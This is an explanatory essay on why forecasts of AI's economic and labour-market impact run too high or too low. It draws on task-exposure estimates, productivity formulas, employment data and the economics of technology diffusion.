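# Context neglect in forecasts of AI's economic and social impact: why they run too high and too low

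## What an impact forecast contains and what it can leave out

An impact forecast is a prediction of how a technology will change the economy or society, such as "AI will add 5 percent to output by 2035" or "chatbots will make teenagers lonelier". A capability forecast is about the technology itself, such as how accurately a program will read X-rays or when a computer will write working software without help. The definition of technology forecasting in the National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* includes the "invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance, or rate of diffusion" of a machine, material or technique. Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its users over time, including how intensively they use it. The definition therefore goes beyond capability, but it does not include output, jobs or social life.

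People often confuse forecasts of when an AI capability will exist with forecasts of when it will have measurable effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, separates three stages. First, a system with some capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Next, people work it into widely used products. Finally, it begins to have measurable effects on things like productivity and labour markets. Computer scientists mostly predict the first stage, and economists mostly predict the third. A researcher who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on work until 2045 may therefore both be right.

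In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all labour would be automated by 2116. The 69-year gap is a poor measure of how long respondents thought deployment would take, because Sarma and colleagues attribute it partly to how the survey worded its questions. They also warn that the gaps between stages may shrink for AI, which companies can distribute over the internet almost at once.

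People who agree about the technology can still disagree about its effects. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) compares people who expect AI to transform society with people who doubt it, and traces the dispute to three largely non-technical questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible, over what time frame a prediction makes sense, and what path technological development takes in the long run. Their most ambitious example is the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who generalizes from the exponential improvement of microchips. He argues that any single technology levels off but each successor improves faster, so overall growth stays exponential, and he predicts that human and machine intelligence will merge in the mid-2040s. As Fisher and Severini present it, his argument leaves out buyers, employers and regulators. The study does not measure how much of the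 disagreement each argument explains, and the question about non-biological intelligence seems to be about the technology. Still, more engineering knowledge seems unlikely to settle the dispute.

"Context neglect" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term, for forecasting a technology's effects from its capabilities alone and ignoring the conditions in which it will be used. Some of those conditions reduce the effect, such as slow adoption, missing skills, restrictive rules or bottlenecks elsewhere in the work. Others increase it, such as falling costs, new uses, follow-on inventions or supportive policy. Many of the conditions that reduce the effect are missing complementary assets, which are the other things a technology needs to produce benefits, such as equipment, skills, data, redesigned work and distribution.

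The conditions matter most for a general-purpose technology, which firms use across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Economists usually look for the effect of such technologies in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. They calculate TFP growth by subtracting the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of income, from the growth of output. If output grows by 3 percent, capital by 4 percent and hours worked by 1 percent, and capital earns a third of all income, TFP grows by 3 − 4/3 − 2/3 = 1 percent. Because TFP growth is a remainder, it also includes the effects of better management and measurement error. It misses whatever people value but do not pay for.

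### Four factors between a capability and its impact

A simple product puts these conditions in order:

impact = gain per use × share adopting × share of the gain realised after reorganisation × multiplier from new uses

The gain per use is the improvement from using the technology as its designers intended, added up over every place where someone could use it. Tests of the technology measure something close to this. The share adopting, from 0 to 1, is the fraction of that potential use that actually happens. The share realised, also from 0 to 1, is the fraction of the gain that reaches the final result. A tool may save an hour that the firm then loses waiting for an approval, and the saving reaches the final result only once the firm has rearranged its work. The multiplier starts at 1 and rises as people find uses that the forecaster did not count.

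Anyone who forecasts from the technology alone sets the last three factors to 1. This assumes that everyone uses the technology, that the full gain is realized, and that no one finds new uses for it. Few people would defend these assumptions, but forecasters make them by leaving the factors out.

In an invented example, a forecaster correctly estimates a technology's gain per use and predicts from the technology alone that it will raise output by 10 percent. In year 5 the three missing factors are 0.3, 0.3 and 1, which multiply to 0.09, so output is up by only 0.9 percent and the forecast is about 11 times the actual gain. In year 30 the factors are 0.9, 0.9 and 3, which multiply to 2.43, so output is up by about 24 percent, 2.4 times the forecast.

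Correcting for only part of the context can make a forecast worse. Suppose a forecaster allows for slow adoption and reorganisation but leaves out new uses. The forecast is exactly right for year 5, but for year 30 it is 8.1 percent, which is further from the truth than the naive forecast of 10 percent. Caution about a technology's effects improves a forecast only where the conditions that damp those effects outweigh the conditions that amplify them.

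The product is an accounting tool with limits. Its factors depend on each other, because new uses bring in new adopters and firms that have reorganised are the most likely to find new uses. The example also holds the gain per use fixed, although it grows as the technology improves. Since none of the factors can be negative, multiplying by them can change the size of an effect but cannot turn a gain into a loss.

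### Misjudged technology and salesmanship

In 1940 R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, predicted that uranium-235 would soon heat and light homes, and that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would drive cars. He admitted that nobody had yet worked out any of this, but called the remaining problems "difficulties of detail". *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) uses his forecast to argue against predictions that treat technology as a force with a logic of its own. Part of Langer's mistake, though, was in the engineering. The typewriter-sized plant never existed, so his forecast of the gain per use was wrong regardless of adoption.

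Brown and Duguid draw much the same line between two technologies of their day. Farmers were already growing genetically modified crops, but the industry's forecasters had missed European regulation, consumer boycotts and farmers uprooting their crops for fear that nobody would buy the harvest. Nanotechnology existed mainly as computer simulations, and its forecasters had jumped from what was possible in theory to what was feasible in practice. Both are examples of what Brown and Duguid call tunnel vision, but the nanotechnology forecasts needed better engineering evidence, while the crop forecasts needed better evidence about buyers and governments.

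A forecast that pays attention to society can still misjudge the technology. The same 2001 essay lists natural language processing among the things that always seem to be just around the next corner. About two decades later, millions of people were having fluent conversations with language models.

Exaggerating to sell something differs from context neglect, because the forecaster may know the context perfectly well. Brown and Duguid describe digital-age forecasts as a mixture of "naïve predicting and calculated posturing", and mention products that companies announced only to keep rivals out of a market. An outsider usually cannot tell from the number alone whether a forecast is naïve or calculated. Warnings can also serve a seller. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, accuses some AI executives of stressing danger because regulation would shield them from competitors.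 But salesmanship mostly explains forecasts that are too high, and does little to explain why a forecaster with nothing to sell would underestimate a technology by half.

A year earlier, Brown and Duguid had set out the tunnel metaphor in the introduction to *The Social Life of Information*, where they compare enthusiasts for information technology to a driver who sees the destination and little else. They write that these enthusiasts lose sight of "context, background, history, common knowledge, social resources". They mean chiefly resources that people would miss and obstacles that designers run into. They give much less attention to the ways context can amplify a technology's effects, which the best-known maxim about technology forecasts does cover.

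### Amara's law

According to Amara's law, people tend to overestimate a technology's short-run effects and underestimate its long-run effects. Roy Amara (1925–2007) was an American engineer who spent 18 years at the Stanford Research Institute. In 1970 he became president of the Institute for the Future, a non-profit that helps companies and governments think about the long term (obituary in Boing Boing, *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP*, 2008).

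Nobody seems to know exactly when Amara first stated his law. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates it to 1978 and notes a similar, older saying: in 1965 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited a "modern maxim" that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. A footnote to the science writer Matt Ridley's newspaper column *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* gives the account of Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984. Saffo believed that the first written version was in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. He said that Amara did not name the law, felt uncomfortable with the name and regarded the law as a rule of thumb. In *Amara's law*, Atkins (2001) passed on an email from Richard Dalton of the Institute, who said that colleagues there disagreed about the wording. The law therefore began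 as an experienced forecaster's observation, with no data set behind it, and testing it requires forecasts with known outcomes.

In *Amara's Law* (Digitopoly, 2026), the economist Shane Greenstein argues that early forecasts run high and later ones run low because forecasters attend to the technology and not to the economic system it enters. Early on, technologists overlook friction. A product that works in the laboratory still has to get through procurement, compatibility checks, training and the quiet resistance of people with settled routines, in organisations whose departments have their own budgets and goals. Later forecasts run low because these frictions eventually give way and thousands of firms and users experiment in parallel. No single person or organisation knows beforehand what they will find. In terms of the four factors, the same people leave out the two shares early on and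 the multiplier later.

Greenstein's main illustration is digital music. MP3 compression solved the engineering problem by making audio files small enough to send over ordinary internet connections while keeping the sound acceptable. Napster, a file-sharing service that opened in 1999, then proved that listeners wanted such files. But there was no set of licences, no convenient way to pay, and little reason for record companies to cooperate. The gain per use was real and listeners took up the technology fast, yet hardly any of that gain became a working business. With revenues falling and lawsuits in the headlines, an observer at the time could reasonably have decided that digital music was hype.

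A newer format, Advanced Audio Coding (AAC), improved on MP3, but Greenstein gives as much weight to the licensing around it. Patent pools combined the rights of many owners, set standard terms and collected the royalties, so companies could build on AAC under predictable terms. Apple used it for the iPod and the iTunes shop. Piracy continued, but people who preferred to buy music legally now could. Over the following two decades, streaming services such as Spotify and Apple Music combined licensing, distribution and listening in one product, customers came to accept monthly subscriptions, and people began to find new music through social media. The change had by then gone well beyond smaller files to how people produce, distribute, discover and pay for music.

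The story fits the law well, perhaps too well, because Greenstein chose it knowing how it ended. He would have written a different column about a format that had failed in the courts. The story also shows why a forecaster has to name the outcome. The effect was large and immediate for listeners with a Napster account, but it was at first a loss for record companies. No estimate of compression efficiency, however carefully scaled by adoption, would have predicted that loss.

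Greenstein says that anyone who claims to have predicted the commercial internet "is selling something", and that the new kinds of work and services around language models "cannot be forecast" either. That may be true of the particulars, but a forecaster who therefore leaves out new uses has set the multiplier at exactly 1. That is a definite prediction, and an unlikely one for a general-purpose technology. It would be more honest to give a range of multipliers for the long run, even if the range is embarrassingly wide.

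### Paths that do not follow the law

The four factors do not imply that a forecast will start too high and end too low. The table shows three paths, using invented numbers. Each cell is the true effect as a fraction of the technology-only forecast, calculated by multiplying the share adopting, the share realised and the multiplier.

| Path | Year 5 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Amara's law | 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.43 |
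| Never catches up | 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.4 × 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.29 |
| Ahead from the start | 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12 | 0.95 × 0.95 × 4 = 3.61 |

Nuclear power belongs in the middle row. Brown and Duguid report that as late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have many times more reactors by the end of the century than the hundred or so it ended up with. Unforeseen technical problems, cost, protest, regulation and the interests of gas and coal producers held nuclear power back, and these obstacles persisted. The World Wide Web is closer to the bottom row. Its growth exploded after the release of Mosaic, an early graphical browser, and Brown and Duguid remark that forecasters rarely foresee such growth and often predict it where it doesn't occur.

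Ridley goes further than Amara by estimating when the crossing happens. He says people expect too much of an innovation over ten years, too little over twenty, and get it about right at fifteen. The crossing comes when the three neglected factors multiply to 1. If both shares are 0.9, the multiplier has to reach about 1.23, and how soon that happens, if it happens at all, depends on the technology. One of Ridley's examples fits poorly with fifteen years. He writes that inventors had perfected light bulbs, dynamos, turbines and motors by 1885, but that electricity began to transform factories only in the early decades of the twentieth century.

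## From tasks AI can do to jobs and output

Forecasters of AI's effect on work have focused mostly on the gain per use, which they usually estimate by counting tasks. This gives a figure called exposure, the share of tasks in an occupation or economy that a technology could in principle do or speed up.

A forecaster starts with a list of the tasks in each occupation, usually from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's online database of occupations. Experts, paid raters or a language model then judge which tasks a machine could do. The forecaster adds up the judgements, weighting each occupation by its number of workers or their pay. For example, a bookkeeper might spend 40 percent of the week entering invoices, 30 percent reconciling accounts and 30 percent talking to clients. If software can enter invoices and reconcile accounts, the job is 70 percent exposed. That figure doesn't depend on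 whether the employer buys the software or what the bookkeeper does with the time saved.

### The 47 percent

Frey and Osborne (2013) made the best-known estimate of this kind in *The Future of Employment*, putting about 47 percent of US employment at high risk of computerisation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the O*NET descriptions of 70 occupations that they felt confident about. They marked an occupation 1 if the computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 otherwise.

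Frey and Osborne then picked nine O*NET ratings for abilities that they expected machines to lack for another decade or two. Three ratings concerned perception and manipulation, such as finger dexterity, two concerned creativity, and four concerned social intelligence, such as negotiation and persuasion. They used a statistical model of how the nine ratings related to the 70 labels to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was computerisable. Occupations with a probability above 0.7, which they called high risk, employed 47 percent of the 138 million workers in the data, or about 65 million people.

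To check the model, Frey and Osborne repeatedly trained it on half of the labels and had it predict the other half. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect sorting and 0.5 is chance. So the labels were consistent with the nine ratings, but the test could not show that the labels were right. They acknowledge that nobody can judge that until an occupation has been computerised.

They also did not mean the figure as a forecast of job losses. They made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they named much of the missing context themselves: wages and the price of equipment, regulation and political resistance, and the way workers move to other tasks when machines take over some of theirs. They also considered only the jobs that existed in 2010, which excludes any that the technology might create. Yet they suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline,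 with high-risk occupations being automated relatively soon, perhaps within a decade or two. A reader could easily take that as a prediction of mass unemployment.

Part of the trouble was that an exposure score depends on the technology the rater has in mind. Frey and Osborne expected creative and social work to be safest, and found that risk fell as wages and education rose. They put office clerks and cashiers at high risk, but most management, legal, computing and engineering work at the low end of their list. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure based on use of Anthropic's model Claude. By that measure, AI use at work was almost entirely in management, professional, sales and office jobs by 2026. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, and one company's product is only a proxy for AI use in general.

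### Counting tasks instead of occupations

Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same probability of automation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title do quite different tasks. Frey and Osborne put the risk for bookkeeping and accounting clerks at 98 percent, but only 24 percent of those clerks do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople the risk was 92 percent, but only 4 percent work without either.

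Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities and did not reassess what machines could do. Using a survey in which workers report their own tasks, they estimated how the probabilities varied among American workers with those tasks and with factors such as education and sector. They then predicted a probability for each worker surveyed in 21 member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. The share of workers with a probability above 70 percent was 9 percent both in the United States and on average across the 21 countries, ranging from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

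Much of the drop from 47 to 9 percent comes from counting jobs above a threshold, so it is a weaker rejection of the earlier estimate than it appears. Suppose that, of 100 jobs, half are 80 percent automatable and half are 40 percent automatable. Fifty are above the 70 percent threshold. If the same tasks were spread evenly, every job would be 60 percent automatable and none would be above the threshold, although machines could do just as much work. The recount had a similar effect, with fewer jobs scoring very high and fewer scoring very low. The 9 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how much work would change in the other 91 percent of jobs.

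Arntz and colleagues also warned against reading their own figure as job losses, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch tasks, and new technology creates jobs by raising demand and competitiveness. A forecast that ignores these effects would put job losses too high, and it could put output too low because it leaves out the growth in demand.

A later OECD recount put 14 percent of jobs at high risk of automation on average, and 10 percent in the United States, as of 2012. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) then compared these risk scores with employment in 38 occupations across 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Total employment grew in every country, by 8.4 percent on average. It grew no more slowly in countries with more jobs at risk, and productivity tended to grow faster there.

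Across occupations, however, employment grew by 6 percent in the riskier half and 18 percent in the less risky half. The few occupations that shrank mostly had high risk scores, and employment in some clerical jobs fell by 13.5 percent. But food preparation assistants, who had the highest risk score, were among the fastest-growing groups.

The scores therefore helped predict which occupations would grow slowly, but gave almost no information about total employment. Even the slower growth may not be due to automation, because comparing growth rates cannot separate its effects from those of offshoring, changing tastes or the recovery from the financial crisis. Seven years is also a short period for testing a claim about a decade or two. Surprisingly, the employment rate of people with little education held up, which the OECD attributes to a fall in the number of such people. A list of tasks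 does not include such changes in the supply of workers.

### From tasks to total factor productivity

Economists who want a figure for output add prices to the task count. They rely on a result named after the economist Charles Hulten: when one part of the economy gets cheaper to run, TFP rises by roughly the saving multiplied by that part's share of total spending. If a task absorbs 10 percent of spending and its cost falls by 20 percent, TFP rises by about 2 percent. Applied to AI, the rule becomes:

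TFP gain ≈ share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × average cost saving × labour's share of value added

In a 2024 column for Project Syndicate, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used this reasoning against much larger forecasts, such as Goldman Sachs's prediction that generative AI would raise world output by 7 percent over a decade. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* gives Acemoglu's calculation as 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent over ten years. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own inputs into the same formula and get 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8 percent.

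Korinek and colleagues use a close relative of the formula for three scenarios running to 2030, to which they attach no probabilities.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek, modest | Korinek, substantial | Korinek, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Share of those done with AI | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Saving per use | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.30 (log) | 0.45 (log) | 0.80 (log) |
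| Labour's share | 0.535 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.72% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |

The measures in each row are not exactly the same. Acemoglu, like Aghion and Bunel, asks what share of exposed tasks would be profitable to automate, while Korinek and colleagues ask how often people actually use AI for them. Korinek and colleagues also express savings as logarithms, so their 0.45 means that a task becomes about 36 percent cheaper and their 0.30 means about 26 percent, close to Acemoglu's 27 percent. Their modest scenario is nearly Acemoglu's forecast compressed into six years. The bottom row is a first approximation. In Korinek and colleagues' full model, the gains in the two larger scenarios are 3.1 and 13.4 percent.

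The share of exposed tasks that firms find worth automating, or where people use AI, is the only input that clearly represents context. It corresponds to the share adopting. Exposure, the saving and labour's share together make up the gain per use. The share of the gain realised after reorganisation has no row of its own, so it has to be included in the saving per use. A saving measured in a trial where the tool was already fitted to the job will be too large for a firm that has not done that work. No row allows for new uses, which fixes that multiplier at 1.

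Someone who looked only at capability would set the share adopting to 1, which would raise Acemoglu's forecast to 2.9 percent and Aghion and Bunel's to 13.7 percent. The two would still differ by a factor of almost five, about half the current factor. The forecasts differ most in their figures for exposure, one of which is three times the other. Exposure depends on what the technology can do and how much of the economy consists of such tasks.

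### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no term for the adjustment costs firms face as they train staff, rebuild processes and, often, run old and new systems side by side. Korinek and colleagues also leave out a possible feedback loop in which displaced workers spend less and the weaker demand leads to more job losses. Including either would lower the forecast for the early years.

Other omissions make the forecast too low. The formula adds up savings on tasks that people already do, so a product that nobody could make before AI adds nothing to the forecast. Korinek and colleagues let AI create new tasks for workers, up to one for every two automated in the modest scenario. But a new task in their model costs the same as the existing ones, so it returns income to workers without raising productivity.

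They also include faster research, but in a restricted form. Research spending is a share of GDP, so if AI raises GDP by 5 percent, the research budget grows by 5 percent, which might lift yearly TFP growth from 1.00 to 1.05 percent. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI. Korinek and colleagues call such effects a likely lower bound, because in their model new ideas never improve AI itself. That restriction may already be out of date. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) write that AI tools already appear to speed up research and development, citing the recent apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics and work on proteins.

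The formula also doesn't measure the effect on jobs. It treats a task the same whether AI performs it alone or helps a worker do it, as long as the cost falls by the same amount. In the substantial scenario, AI handles 12 percent of the economy's work (0.30 × 0.40). If it automates half of that and one new task appears for every two it takes over, workers lose a net 3 percent of their tasks. If it automates nine-tenths and no new tasks appear, they lose 10.8 percent. The estimated TFP gain is 3.2 percent in both cases.

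### Exposure and the labour market since 2022

Labour data from 2025 and 2026 can be used to test exposure scores made for language models. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American workers at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of O*NET tasks.

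They found no sign of widespread job loss among workers overall. Employment rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. The decline came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright.

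Earlier versions of the study reported gaps of 13 and 16 percent, which makes the growth look faster than it was. Those figures came from a regression that adjusted for conditions at each firm. On the current, simpler measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard that now tracks these employment trends monthly.

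About half of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that AI eliminated 19 percent of these jobs. A graduate who takes a warehouse job instead of becoming a programmer widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in one group and raising it in the other. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds at these firms fell by only about 2 percent. But comparing the groups would miss any effect that AI had on both.

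Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results are descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, which could mean that the market for graduates weakened for other reasons, or that AI reduces employment specifically in jobs that depend on what people learn in college. Some of the gap opened before ChatGPT, around the pandemic. It is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and the ADP firms are bigger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that the estimates adjusting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the researchers set them up.

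Other evidence favours some role for AI. By November 2022 the pandemic distortion had roughly disappeared, and exposed occupations have since fallen below their earlier relative position. The usual rival explanation is rising interest rates, which made firms cut back hiring at about the same time, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), a separate note by the same researchers, concludes that rates explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring poorly. That fall also persists when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded. AI therefore seems likely to account for some of the gap, but there is no good estimate of how much.

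In a 2025 study of Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots, linked the answers to official employment records, and found no significant effect on earnings or hours. This design records who actually uses AI, which an exposure score can only estimate. But people and firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those who do may be the ones who expected to gain anyway. Lee (2026), in *Position*, adds that a shortage of workers can itself lead a firm to invest in AI, rather than the reverse. A comparison of workers who already have jobs also provides little evidence about people whom firms never hired. The American data show the change among those people, so the Danish and American results can both be right.

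Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, found the labour-market effects so far "small and somewhat mixed", with some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. They also judged the effect on aggregate productivity small, because the recent pickup in US productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. Their review can weigh studies against each other, but it is limited by the weaknesses of those studies, and national totals are too coarse to show a change confined to one age group.

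The task formula also predicts small effects in mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues start all their scenarios from an estimate that AI affected 14 percent of the economy's tasks and that people used it for a tenth of those, or 1.4 percent of all work. Their starting values for the saving per use give a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent, too small to stand out from ordinary fluctuations. Their scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027.

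## How fast a technology spreads

Forecasts of AI's effect on output depend heavily on the share of exposed work that people will actually do with AI, which ranges from 20 to 60 percent in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios. Since the 1950s, economists have studied how fast such shares rise, starting with Zvi Griliches's work on how American farmers took up a new kind of maize seed.

### The S-shaped curve

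Hybrid corn comes from crossing inbred lines of the plant, and it yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary seed. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to its spread in each state and in smaller crop districts. In almost every area use grew slowly, sped up until about the halfway point, and slowed again as it neared its final level. The formula is:

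Y(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Y is the share that has adopted by time t, K is the ceiling it approaches, b is the growth rate, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. Each year the share rises by about bY(1 − Y/K). Growth is therefore slow at the start, when there are few users, and at the end, when few potential users remain.

The share reaches 10 percent of its ceiling when e^−(a + bt) equals 9, which means a + bt = −2.2. It reaches 90 percent when a + bt = +2.2. Since a + bt rises by b each year, the climb from 10 to 90 percent takes about 4.4/b years. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) uses a growth rate of 1.0 as a benchmark, and at that rate the climb takes 4.4 years. At a rate of 0.5 it takes 8.8 years.

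Griliches then asked why the curves differed. Farmers in parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that share only after 1948. Good hybrids for the South hardly existed before the mid-1940s, so the delay is not good evidence that southern farmers were more conservative. Breeders had to develop separate strains for each locality, and seed companies went first where they could sell the most seed.

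Once hybrid seed was on sale, farmers switched faster where they stood to gain more. Hybrids raised yields by about the same percentage everywhere, so they added more bushels per acre on good land and brought in more money on farms with many acres of corn. Profit also explained most of the differences in the ceiling, the share of corn land that hybrids eventually covered. By 1959 they covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but only 30 to 60 percent in the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where they were often unprofitable. Indexes of living standards did not help Griliches explain the differences between states, though he admitted that poor farmers and poor corn land tended to go together.

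In 1961, Edwin Mansfield applied a similar method to 12 innovations in coal, iron and steel, brewing and railways, most of which required firms to buy new equipment. According to Metcalfe's summary in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, it took 5 to 10 years on average for half of the firms in an industry to start using an important innovation. Profitability and the cost of the equipment accounted for about nine-tenths of the differences in how fast the innovations spread.

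*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, reviews economists' two main explanations for why adoption follows an S-shaped curve. In the first, adoption spreads like an infection, as people learn about a technology from those who already use it. In the second, firms differ in size, skills and needs, which leads some to adopt early and others late. A publicity campaign should speed up adoption if the first explanation is right, and a price cut should if the second is. But the two explanations can produce the same curve, so a forecaster can't tell from a good fit what would change the speed of adoption.

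A forecaster who extends the curve also assumes that K and b stay the same. Metcalfe points out that there is no particular reason they should. The technology improves as people use it, its price changes as suppliers expand, and makers of the older product improve it in response. Griliches likewise expected better hybrids to raise the ceiling.

### Arrival, share of users and intensity of use

The logistic curve usually describes the share of potential users who have started using a technology. A forecaster also needs to know when the technology arrives in a place and how intensively people use it.

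Almost no Iowa farmer planted all of his corn land with hybrid seed the first time he tried it, so the share of farmers using the seed was larger than the share of land planted with it. Mansfield found similarly gradual adoption inside railway companies. Of 30 randomly chosen companies, more than 70 percent took over eight years to switch fully to diesel locomotives, and 10 percent took more than 14. Total use is the share of firms that have adopted a technology multiplied by the average extent of use among adopters, and both take years to rise. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report that technologies no longer follow a logistic curve once intensity of use is counted.

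Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 15 technologies arrived in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. They inferred each date from how far growth in use had already slowed, because their model implies that use grows quickly just after a technology arrives and then more slowly. In the working version of the study, Comin and Hobijn (2008) dated the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The method gave plausible and precise dates for only about two-thirds of the country-technology pairs.

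Adoption lags have shortened a great deal. In the 2008 version, half of the countries took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology about 4.3 years faster for each decade later it was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so the digital revolution did not start it.

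Fink and colleagues, working for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. The table gives some of their estimates. The last column compares intensity of use in developing economies with that in advanced ones.

| Technology | Invented | Average lag (years) | Relative intensity in developing economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
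| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

Developing economies got the internet quickly but used it less than half as intensively as developed ones. The 4G row overstates adoption because the data count people within reach of a network, not people who use it. Solar power has spread slowly even though it is a recent invention. Its lag is measured from 1954, when Bell Labs made a silicon cell, long before anyone would have chosen solar to power a city, so part of that lag is the time it took to make the technology worth buying.

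### AI use in late 2026

When the US Census Bureau first included AI in its regular business survey, in September 2023, 3.7 percent of firms had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The figure had reached about 10 percent by late 2025. As Tabarrok (2026) explains in *AI and Employment*, the Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 percent. With the new wording, it reached 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Part of the rise from 3.7 to 24.6 percent therefore comes from the change of question.

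The U.S. Census Bureau has since changed its wording again. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that after an executive order the Bureau began asking firms on 19 October about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called AI.

The share of firms using AI is only a quarter partly because the Census counts a corner shop and a national bank as one firm each. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that about 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers. In Willison's chart, 40.7 percent of these large firms used AI by October 2026, compared with 21 to 24 percent in every size group below 50 employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports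 that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when larger employers are given more weight.

Other measures are higher still. An Atlanta Fed survey of senior executives found that 78 percent of the workforce was employed at firms using AI in November 2025. Executives may know more about their firms' AI use, but may also feel some pressure to report it. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) makes clear that these data cover customers of Ramp, a company that handles business payments. Those customers may not resemble the average firm. Benaich also lists a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use somewhere in their organisation. More than a third of those respondents worked at organisations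 with over a billion dollars in revenue.

Surveys of workers instead measure how often people use AI at work. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports Gallup figures for the third quarter of 2026, when 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 percent used it daily. The 53 percent includes people who rarely use it. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) gives 28 percent for use at least once a week, from a study in which Gallup was a partner.

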